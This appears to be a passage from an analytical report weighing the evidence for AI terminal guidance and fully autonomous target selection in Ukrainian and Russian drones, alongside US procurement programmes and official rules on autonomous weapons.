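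The success rate without terminal guidance is less certain than the rate with it. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that the success rate for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones is 10–15 per cent, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50 per cent. Kirichenko (2025) reports that guidance raises the rate from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent, and that starting range looks like the skilled pilots' baseline. Guidance may therefore multiply an ordinary pilot's success rate by five or more and an expert's by about two. CSIS summarises guided attacks as three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits its ranges only if the rate without guidance is 20 per cent.

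All of this fits the simple explanation that guidance lets ordinary pilots perform better than experts do by hand. Pilots can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. For an army short of trained people, that probably matters as much as the resistance to jamming.

It is also unclear which attacks the 70–80 per cent figure includes. One Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that units struggled to get small guided drones close enough to a target. If half the drones never got close enough to lock on, and 75 per cent of the rest hit, the success rate per launch would be about 38 per cent. That would still be a large improvement, but a commander who planned on 75 per cent would run out of drones. "Hit" is also used loosely here, since operators expect the drone to land within a reasonable radius, not on a particular part of a tank.

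### Molniya and Lancet

Russia has put terminal guidance into one of its cheapest aircraft, the Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood. Volunteers built it in garages before the Russian government paid for mass production. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a later CSIS study, reports that every mass-produced version now has basic homing. After an operator locks on to a target, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, but it can't tell a tank from a tractor.

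In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 twin-engined Molniya-2 drones and about 400 Lancets. The figures appear to come from a Russian news site, so they may be propaganda or guesswork, but the difference in price makes the ratio believable. A Molniya originally cost about $300, and a version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000, while a Lancet costs around $50,000. Even if all 2,200 had been the expensive version, they would have cost about half as much as the 400 Lancets.

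The 2,200 launches include drones that crashed or were shot down, and Bondar describes the homing as a backup in case the signal is lost, so there were fewer guided attacks than launches.

The Lancet has a more sophisticated reputation. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach, which "takes over and does the job". The manufacturer has also credited Lancets with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists, who have their own reasons to play down a Russian weapon, studied the footage and told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person steering. If they are right, the Lancet used less autonomy in that attack than the cheaper foam drone offers as standard.

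### Who approves the target in Ukrainian drones

**TFL-1** is The Fourth Law's terminal guidance module, which can take over flying a drone for the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use an FPV drone fitted with it, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. NPR's reporter watched a test in a field outside Kyiv, where the pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock, and the pilot let go of the control stick while the drone flew itself to the car. This was a company demonstration with a cooperative target in the open, so it shows how the system works but not how often it works in combat.

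The company's head of testing said that humans select the target. Azhnyuk said the underlying technology can also let a drone choose a target by itself. By early 2025 his company was already testing automatic targeting as a later stage of its plans. The company could therefore remove human selection from its current product.

**Bumblebee** is an American FPV drone made by Perennial Autonomy, a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. A source close to the company told Janes (2026) that the drone's software proposes targets "which the human operator then chooses from". The source said the company doesn't support fully autonomous target selection and had sent Ukraine tens of thousands of Bumblebees.

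**Hornet.** Perennial Autonomy's fixed-wing attack drone is much harder to classify, because it is human-directed by a German account and an autonomous weapon by a Russian one. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) attributes that figure, for the three months to 2 September 2026, to a single unnamed defence source. The German newspaper BILD, relayed by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reported that software highlights and ranks possible targets and that an operator approves one over a Starlink satellite link. A Russian article, РИАМО's *Hornet*, says the operator loads reference images before launch and the drone picks the priority target itself. If the link fails, the drone supposedly flies to the target's last known position and searches for it alone.

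Another Russian source, the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin, said that the Hornet uses preset algorithms to navigate and recognise objects and has no "smart AI", according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). This doesn't establish whether the Hornet or its operator selects the target, because a weapon that follows preset rules can still select its own targets, as the Harpy does.

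The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *ВСУ массированно запускают милдстрайк Hornet по россиянам* (2026) adds that most Hornets follow a pre-programmed route, while operators fly the others directly. A pre-programmed route is enough to hit a building but not a moving truck, whose position can't be entered hours ahead. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (2026) reports that Ukraine also sends AI-aided drones of this range after cargo trucks and fuel tankers. To hit one that is moving, either an operator must still be connected when the drone arrives, or the software must pick the truck.

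Starlink doesn't work inside Russia, as the aviation analyst Kostiantyn Kryvolap points out in 24 Канал's *Бьют на 2000 километров*, so a connection is hardest to explain there. BILD's account therefore fits attacks in occupied Ukraine better than attacks on Russian territory. People probably approve most Hornet strikes on moving vehicles, but the public evidence can't rule out exceptions.

Even agreement between Russian and Ukrainian media wouldn't prove much, because one side's press may be repeating the other's claims. Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, a Ukrainian profile of the drone, relied on Russian analyses of wreckage and on published reports to avoid giving Russian forces new information.

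**Long-range drones.** Ukraine's Lyutyi has flown more than 1,250 kilometres to its targets. CSIS found in 2025 that it could fly parts of the route by itself, but that the final approach was mainly manual. One operator described receiving a 15–20-page mission plan with minute-by-minute instructions. Kryvolap now thinks all Ukrainian long-range drones carry AI and that a pilot is unlikely to be steering at the end. He infers this from how hard it is to keep a link over Russia, not from inside knowledge. Either way, people pick the refinery or airfield well before launch.

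In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia and launched them at air bases from the beds of trucks (CNAS, 2025). Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that operators had controlled the drones remotely and that some had lost their signal. Those drones reportedly switched to AI guidance, continued along a planned route and struck targets that planners had chosen before the attack. This fallback works like ordinary terminal guidance over a longer distance. The only source for it is the SBU, which carried out the operation and had good reason to impress Russia with it.

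**Interceptor drones** hunt other drones, so they bring machines from both sides into contact. The best-described example is the Russian Yolka. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), it is a "fire-and-forget" interceptor that launches from a catapult, homes in by itself, and rams its target without an explosive charge. One Russian blogger posted footage of a Yolka bringing down a large Ukrainian drone. The Yolka is human-directed if a soldier chooses what to launch it at. Its target has no software for firing back.

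The Fourth Law has described a more autonomous design, in which sentry drones in front of a trench would watch the sky and take off by themselves when an enemy FPV drone approached. That would be an autonomous weapon, though a purely defensive one. Ukraine already has many interceptors, including Perennial Autonomy's Merops, but public descriptions give more detail on their speed and price than on who authorises each attack.

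### Changes between June 2025 and autumn 2026

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army was using AI drones at scale, based partly on accounts from people who had tried to make them work. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years called it "raw" and said it performed poorly on small drones near the front. The drones also had trouble following moving targets.

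By autumn 2026, 10,000 Hornets had been used in a single summer and tens of thousands of Bumblebees had been delivered. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says AI helps its mid-range drones navigate without GPS and identify targets at the end of the flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). The TFL-1 flies by itself over 500 metres. According to that manufacturer, small drones' cameras couldn't recognise targets at that distance in 2025. Part of this apparent improvement may not be real, because following an object that a pilot has already marked is easier than recognising one.

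Later events don't clearly refute the institute, which was describing the situation in June 2025 and reserved the term "AI" for systems that do more than track targets, such as software that identifies and selects targets by itself. Much less has changed in target selection than in tracking. In September 2026, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) still reported that the technology couldn't fully replace the operator. Russia's V2U reportedly chooses its own targets, and it is unclear whether the Hornet does. In the other Ukrainian attack drones described here, a person selects the target, as official Ukrainian policy favours. President Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027.

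### The share of drones with guidance

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, against a total production of nearly 2 million, which is where the often-repeated figure of 0.5 per cent comes from. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote both CSIS studies, cautioned in Breaking Defense (2025) that the real number of AI-guided drones might be much higher. She also estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, to have AI guidance. The institute's mid-year assessment suggests that Ukraine was far from reaching that goal.

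Only a rough check is possible for 2026. *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026) quotes Azhnyuk as saying that Ukraine would produce over 7 million FPV drones during the year. At the summer's pace, Ukraine would use about 40,000 Hornets a year. Adding 90,000 Bumblebees, roughly the upper limit of "tens of thousands", gives 130,000, or just under 2 per cent of 7 million. The comparison is crude because both drones come from an American company and the Hornet isn't an FPV drone. It also leaves out every drone with a module from The Fourth Law or its competitors, so the true share is probably higher.

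There is no reliable count of drones with terminal guidance, in large part because the guidance comes in modules that fit ordinary FPV drones. In 2025 The Fourth Law's module cost $50–100 and fitted between the rails that normally hold the drone's camera. A factory's output figures therefore don't show how many drones received one.

The people who might know how widely terminal guidance is used are unreliable sources. Manufacturers want orders, and Azhnyuk calls his own company number one in Ukraine. Both armies hide what works, and Ukrainian officials refused to tell CSIS what technology their long-range drones use. Soldiers speak more freely, but each sees only one sector for a few months. Jajcay left the front in early 2025, before most of these systems arrived in quantity, while a soldier in a Hornet unit in 2026 might easily conclude that guided drones were the norm across the front.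 Even a complete record of guidance modules wouldn't show how many attacks used them, because a pilot with a clear signal can still fly the drone by hand until it hits.

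## Claims of fully autonomous attacks and the evidence for them

With terminal guidance, a pilot marks the target and software flies the drone the rest of the way. There are also five widely repeated claims that drones attacked targets nobody had marked. They concern the Kargu-2 in Libya, Ukraine's Saker Scout, a Ukrainian test of drones in "Terminator mode", Russia's V2U, and a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

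Proving that an attack was fully autonomous requires showing that the weapon could select and attack a target by itself, that no operator was in contact with it, and that its software selected the target in that attack. Evidence is graded as weak if it consists only of testimony, moderate if physical evidence also supports the weapon's ability and the lack of contact, and strong if a recording or onboard log also shows the software selecting the target. None of the five claims has strong evidence.

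### Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported on fighting a year earlier, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It listed the Kargu-2 among lethal autonomous weapons "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

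Some newspapers took this to mean that a machine had killed people on its own decision for the first time, but the panel had not claimed that. Its sentence about the hunt covers ordinary armed drones as well as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions, and "programmed to" describes what a weapon can do. The panel did not identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed while out of contact with its operator. Its job was to monitor an arms embargo, so it needed to establish that the drones had reached Libya, whatever their settings.

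STM, which makes the Kargu-2, had advertised the drone's machine learning. After the publicity, it said that an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks. STM had a commercial motive for both statements, so neither is conclusive, and the evidence for an autonomous attack is weak.

### Saker Scout

In October 2023 Saker, the manufacturer of the Saker Scout quadcopter, told New Scientist that the drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and that Ukrainian forces had used it on a small scale to attack without human approval. Ukraine's Defence Ministry had approved the drone for service the month before, so there is little doubt that it existed and that soldiers had it. But the Scout can also use the same recognition software to look for targets and report them to a crew, and the approval doesn't show which mode soldiers used. The evidence for autonomous attacks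 is weak because Saker was describing its own product and didn't identify a particular attack that anyone could check.

### The "Terminator" test

New Scientist also published the first account of the Terminator test, on 10 June 2026. According to Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry told the magazine about drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

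Ten quadcopters reportedly covered three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, with no link to an operator. Ukrainian forces later found two or so Russian soldiers and a truck that the drones had apparently hit.

If this is accurate, the drones were unsupervised weapons by any definition, because nobody chose the soldiers as targets or could have called the drones back. The claim is also technically plausible, because software that attacks every person or vehicle in an area doesn't have to tell friend from enemy, which is much of what makes target selection difficult.

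But the witness had supplied the technology and was not present at the test, and no recording shows the attacks. Drones without a link can't send back video, although a separate reconnaissance drone could have filmed them. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) quotes the supplier as saying "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". By that standard, two soldiers and a truck is a modest result for ten drones, unless little else was in the area. Artillery and piloted drones were also hitting Russian troops around Chasiv Yar at the time, so nobody could tell from casualties found later which weapon had caused them. The evidence is weak, although the story is more specific than Saker's and may well be true.

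### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian fixed-wing drone with a warhead of about three kilograms. The electric version can fly 40–60 kilometres, and the petrol version more than 100. Ukrainian specialists have taken recovered drones apart, so the evidence in this case includes hardware. Bondar concludes from their findings that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. She bases this on four observations.

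1. **The computer.** The V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for robots and cameras. It is powerful enough to analyse live video on board.
2. **The software.** The drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available vision model. Developers train such a model on labelled pictures, and it then draws a box around each object it finds in a video frame, with a category and a confidence score.
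3. **The missing modem.** Drones recovered in June and July 2025 had LTE modems, which connect to the mobile phone network. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or any other external communication system.
4. **The navigation.** A laser altimeter and stored terrain profiles let the drone fly low without GPS, so it can reach the target area without outside help.

Without a link to an operator, a drone can't reliably hit a moving vehicle unless its software finds one during the flight. The evidence that the later V2Us can attack autonomously is therefore moderate.

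It is less clear how the software identifies what it finds. Bondar writes that it recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which sorts objects into categories and examines one frame at a time. The difference matters for anyone near the target, because software that goes by contrast and motion might attack whatever stands out, whereas a model with categories can at least ignore everything that doesn't resemble a truck.

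The parts also have other uses. Russian engineers have built a reconnaissance V2U with extra batteries and a parachute in place of the warhead, and the recovered software suggests they are working on a courier version. Even some armed V2Us may have had less autonomy than their hardware allows. Ukrainian air defence experts told the New York Times that some V2U tests involved only homing in the last stage of the attack, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian translation of the newspaper's investigation into the Zaporizhzhia strike.

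#### The group attack of May 2025

Bondar's most striking example is an attack by seven V2Us in May 2025. The drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then made a coordinated attack. She regards this as evidence that the drones selected their own targets and made decisions as a group.

However, the attack took place about five months before anyone recovered a V2U without a modem, and the drones that specialists examined in the two months after the attack were all from the generation with modems. An operator could have seen the vehicles on a screen and told the drones to circle. A modem might only have sent data back, but we can't rule out operator contact.

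Some evidence suggests that the drones did send data back. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, said in mid-May that Russia was training the drone's AI while using it at the front. A drone that explodes destroys its memory, so if Russian developers learned much from these attacks, they must have received data from the drones during flight or watched them some other way.

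Bondar acknowledges that her account of the swarm is more speculative. The V2Us have distinctive markings painted on their wings and fly in groups of six or seven at different heights. She suggests that each drone's camera recognises the others by their markings, which would let them coordinate without radio. If air defences shoot one down, the rest reportedly take evasive action and then regroup. The markings fit this explanation, but they could also be there to help launch crews tell the drones apart. The evidence for an autonomous group attack in May 2025 is weak, though the evidence about the later drones is better.

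### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city roughly 14 kilometres from the front. One failed to clear an apartment building next to the station, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

The original investigation is New York Times reporter Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). The headline is stronger than the article, which says that people chose the petrol station and the software chose only the exact target, "most likely propane tanks". The Insider reports the same division. In contrast, Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes what experts believe are the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. International Business Times'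 *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says operators sent the drone only to the "general vicinity" of the station, which would leave more to the software.

All of these outlets were relaying Kramer's findings, so their agreement doesn't corroborate him, and his version takes precedence where they differ. His version also fits Russia's campaign against Ukrainian petrol stations that summer, which bne IntelliNews' *Russia hits over 200 Ukrainian petrol stations in June-July campaign* (2026) puts at about three stations a day. Somebody had chosen petrol stations as targets, and the drone at most selected which part of a station to hit.

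That decision is much smaller than "guided entirely by AI" implies, and the Molniya counts as an autonomous weapon only if the target was the tank rather than the station.

#### The evidence from the wreckage

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists why Ukrainian investigators called the drones autonomous. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none was transmitting radio signals. They arrived in waves, as in other suspected Russian tests. They contained Jetson Orin computers, and the investigators could read the data on the module because it wasn't encrypted. The data included terrain images for navigation and code that they said showed what types of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

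The New York Times article acknowledges, in Antena 3's translation, that a missing antenna alone wouldn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could be following a preset route like an autopilot. The article argues that such a drone wouldn't need an Nvidia chip. But the chip could be there for navigation alone. The same module held the terrain images, and matching them to a camera's view takes a lot of computing, even if the drone then dives at coordinates that someone entered before launch.

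So most of the case depends on the code, and Kramer relies on what Ukrainian officials told him about it. The hardware is better confirmed. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that these were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, though the forensic team says it examined that wreckage as well.

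Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, one of Kramer's experts, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", while Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that "machines are making decisions to strike". Both descriptions could be accurate, because people choose in advance which objects the software looks for, and the software then finds one.

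The city's defenders appear to believe their own account, though they could be mistaken. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that they have put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Netting would help against any small drone, but the sheeting would have little point if the drones were flying to preset coordinates.

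The drone crashed before it reached the station, so the crash site can't show what it was aiming for. Navigation also seems to have failed, and a drone flying to preset coordinates could have hit the same wall. The strike is therefore much better evidence that Russia is testing self-targeting drones than that the drone's own choice of target killed three people. Bondar, as Kramer reports, was suitably careful, saying only that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone "outfitted with such a system".

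The evidence is moderate, but the best of the five. Readable software, as well as a computer, supports the claimed ability, and several observations support the lack of a link.

#### Ukraine's own tests

Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months. He said it had attacked fuel depots and military equipment and had killed no civilians. A former minister is well placed to know this, and his admission is more useful than a manufacturer's claim, but he gave no details that would let outsiders identify a particular attack.

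Tom's Hardware adds, in the same sentence as Fedorov's remarks, that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. If Fedorov said this, the Terminator test has a second and better-placed witness. More likely the writer was recalling the New Scientist story from June, since in Antena 3's translation Fedorov talks only about Crimea. A week earlier, Small Wars Journal was still qualifying its account of the test with "if confirmed". A claim that rests on one absent witness can look established once someone repeats it without that qualification.

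### What wreckage can show

Each of the usual finds has at least one explanation that doesn't involve a machine selecting a target.

| Find | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No modem or antenna | Nobody could redirect or stop the drone | A preset route to fixed coordinates |
| Jetson Orin computer | The drone could analyse video on board | Navigation by camera, or homing on a target a person marked |
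| Stored terrain images | The drone could navigate without GPS | Nothing else, but navigation isn't target selection |
| Vision model and list of target types | The drone could pick out a target by itself | Reconnaissance, or a function that was off during that flight |

The computer is the weakest of these clues, though it gets most of the headlines. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four families of Russian weapons, including an upgraded Shahed long-range drone and a cruise missile. The Jetson Orin starts at $249. As more weapons carry such a computer, investigators will learn less from finding one.

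The finds are more convincing together. A drone with no link to an operator, a working vision model and a list of targets was very probably meant to choose among the targets itself, because its designers would otherwise have had little reason to include the list. Wreckage can therefore show quite well what a weapon could do and that nobody could have stopped it.

The crater and fragments from a strike don't show whether the software selected the target. If two identical Molniyas attacked a petrol station, one programmed to hit fixed coordinates at the north-east corner and the other to find a propane tank, they would leave the same remains if the tank stood in that corner. An onboard log of what the software detected, and when it started the dive, would distinguish them. Investigators are most likely to find such a log in a drone that failed to explode. Film of a drone following a truck around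 a corner without a link to an operator would also be good evidence, provided someone recovered that drone afterwards.

Wreckage is even less reliable for estimating how common autonomous attacks are. Investigators recover the drones that crash or fail to explode, and these may differ from the ones that work. Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day, but the drones still had modems at the time, so his figure isn't a count of autonomous attacks. Investigators can also miss autonomous attacks. A drone with a modem can select its own target while its operator only watches, and investigators who find the modem may wrongly conclude that a person chose the target.

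None of the five cases involves opposing machines reacting to each other. The reported targets were soldiers, vehicles and fuel tanks, and no automated weapon returned fire. The closest case is that of the V2U drones, which reportedly took evasive action after losing one of their group, but this gave the other side's machines nothing new to respond to. For now, people fly the interceptor drones that defend Zaporizhzhia.

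## What procurement programmes and official rules show

Wreckage can show what one drone could do, while budgets and contracts show how many drones an armed force wants and how late they arrive. Official rules set out what commanders may do with them. Both the American Replicator programme and the Russian firm Kronshtadt promised large numbers of cooperating drones and fell well short.

### Replicator's thousands

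On 28 August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said it would help overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes, secured another $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025.

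Two years later, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems and had thousands more on contract, according to T.S. Allen, who had run the first part of the programme. He was speaking in August 2025 at an event recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). He had left a couple of months earlier, so his figure may not include some late deliveries. The Congressional Research Service relies on the same remark, but DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports that several current and former officials suggested a similar total. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified.

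Defense secretary Pete Hegseth testified in June 2025 that Replicator had "made enormous strides towards delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, according to Responsible Statecraft. He did not claim that the programme had reached that number, so his testimony is compatible with a total in the hundreds.

People involved in the programme mostly blamed software. Aditi Kumar, a former deputy director of the Pentagon unit in charge, said that when Hicks promised thousands of drones, "we all went to hardware", although getting them to work together was harder. Allen's team spent about six months just collecting the Pentagon's scattered data in a few places where developers could use it. Replicator also backed some new designs whose makers were still building up their factories. Defense One (2026) adds that the programme had no permanent home or consistent funding, though Kumar said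 money was not the constraint. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, was largely right when he told Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could meet such deadlines only in very limited circumstances.

None of these explanations involves a fear of escalation. But the software trouble matters for flash war, because the theory's central scenario has two swarms facing each other. Kumar said that controlling more than 30 drones together is much more complex than controlling fewer, and that the technology was "not there yet". David Berger, a former head of the US Marine Corps, used the same words about getting aircraft and boats to cooperate without people.

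### Which of them could select a target

The Pentagon has named only some of the systems it bought, and press reports have identified others. Most of them could not have started an exchange of fire by themselves.

| System | Type | Public evidence on target selection |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Loitering munition | In early versions, an operator chooses the target |
| Altius-600 | Loitering munition | Altius drones can reportedly fly a whole mission alone, but the maker's chief executive said an operator decides on each attack |
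| Ghost-X and C-100 | Reconnaissance drones | They look for targets but don't attack them |
| Dive-LD | Underwater vehicle | None |
| DroneHunter F700 | Counter-drone system | None |

Of the systems on the public list, only the Altius has been publicly described as able to attack without a person choosing the target. The undisclosed purchases could include a more autonomous weapon. But even if the Pentagon had delivered every drone on time, the systems on the public list would have done little to bring autonomous weapons into contact with each other.

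Allen expected machines to take over subtasks such as hitting a tank's track instead of its thick armour. He said a chip that could do this would cost about $1,000, doubling the price of an ordinary FPV drone, but he expected the price to fall quickly. He still thought people should decide whether to send the drone, because current AI performs badly in situations unlike its training. This argument would weaken if the technology improved.

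### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and moved its work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. The counter-drone part had already gone to a separate task force.

DAWG received $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

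The increase in actual spending on drones would be much smaller. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion would cover "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, so the request puts one office in charge of money that other parts of the Pentagon used to spend. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports that the department invested more than $6 billion in unmanned systems in the year to November 2026. If the two totals cover roughly the same things, the request is up to nine times the current level. That would still be an enormous expansion, though Congress doesn't have to approve it.

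In July 2026 Hegseth put DAWG, the counter-drone task force and the unit that had created Replicator under a single manager for unmanned systems. That office announced its main deliveries on 4 November. It had supplied the US command for the Middle East with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, more than 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, at a total cost of about $782 million. Seapower Magazine reported the announcement in *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), whose headline figure combines all three categories.

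About 94 per cent of the 25,000 were therefore counter-drone systems. The Pentagon didn't disclose how many of these can fire automatically, or whether any of the attack drones can select a target. Any automatic counter-drone weapons would still be purely defensive, like the guns on warships.

Drone Dominance, a separate $1.1 billion programme, shows the same pattern of large promises and smaller early deliveries. dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had ordered 30,000 small attack drones. The services had accepted a first batch, and manufacturers had shipped nearly 2,000 more. The Pentagon planned in September to buy about 60,000 from the winners of its second competition, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). It wants more than 200,000 "artificial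 intelligence-enabled" drones by 2027, a phrase that could describe either terminal guidance or a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own.

Contract values can overstate what the Pentagon buys. The counter-drone task force signed ten contracts in September 2026 to protect defence sites in the United States, with a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM*. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can order under the contracts, and it may order much less.

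The best evidence of American intent is probably Hegseth's plan to open an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, by 1 October 2027. Armed forces don't usually create a command of that rank for equipment they expect to remain marginal. But its budget won't show who approves each attack. A commander who bought 100 drones and let them attack without approval would do more to test the warnings than one who bought 1,000 capable of selecting targets but had crews approve every attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information doesn't always establish how much people were involved in an attack.

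### Kronshtadt's swarm

Kronshtadt makes the Orion, a large Russian reconnaissance and strike drone. From 2021 it promoted software that would let one operator control a group of drones. The operator would plan the mission and designate targets, while the software divided up the tasks and replaced any lost drone. In the most ambitious version, an uncrewed combat aircraft called Grom would manage up to ten smaller drones and reassign them in flight. Kronshtadt called these smaller drones Molniya, but they are unrelated to the cheap foam drone of the same name.

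Bondar found no public evidence that anyone had fielded such a swarm, and the Ukrainian soldiers she interviewed couldn't confirm one. In 2023 Kronshtadt announced that it would develop swarm software with another drone maker, which she takes as a sign that its own attempt had failed. A year later the company exhibited Grom with a new airframe, but the aircraft was still in development. She argues that a working swarm would probably have appeared over Ukraine, since Russia readily tries out half-finished weapons in combat. This is a good argument about Kronshtadt, but it doesn't cover other Russian developers.

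Even the Orion was less advanced than its publicity suggested. Ukrainian specialists who examined recovered Orions found none of the advanced onboard computers that such autonomy usually needs, and Bondar classes the drone as conventionally piloted with some automated assistance.

By August 2025 observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. It had lost a major investor, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s drone giant Kronshtadt faces bankruptcy as sanctions and strikes bite* reported 40 lawsuits in three months, totalling 626.3 million roubles (about $7.8 million). Khomenko's *Russia’s Flagship Combat Drone Maker Nears Bankruptcy as Sanctions Bite* relayed a Russian report that a bankruptcy petition had been filed. Sanctions had cut off the firm's supply of parts, and it depended almost entirely on government contracts.

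There is moderate evidence of self-targeting in the Russian V2U, so the Kronshtadt case does not show that Russian autonomy is mostly advertising. The V2U became known largely because Ukrainian specialists took captured ones apart. An analyst who relied on exhibitions and company announcements would have overestimated Kronshtadt and could have missed the V2U.

### The American review of autonomous weapons

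Official rules might also explain why weapons that choose their own targets are rare. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior Pentagon officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapons need a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and that realistic tests have shown the weapon to be reliable. Lawyers also have to review each weapon. The deputy secretary can waive most of these requirements for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

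A weapon that attacks only targets chosen by an operator doesn't need the senior officials' approval, so it can reach troops sooner. This gives manufacturers and officers a reason to keep a person selecting the targets. If a later software update removed the operator from target selection, the directive would require approval then.

The review can't explain much of Replicator's shortfall, because the programme's best-known weapons were already human-directed or could be used that way. The Congressional Research Service mentions the directive only when it says Congress might ask whether Replicator complies with it. There is no publicly known case of the reviewers rejecting a working autonomous weapon.

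If the update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 widens the exemptions or removes one of the two approvals, human-directed weapons will lose some of their speed advantage.

### Ukraine's rule on the final stage

Ukraine's Defence Ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets "in the final stages of interception", according to UNITED24 Media's August 2026 article *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. These rules seem hard to reconcile with tens of thousands of drones whose software flies the last part of the attack.

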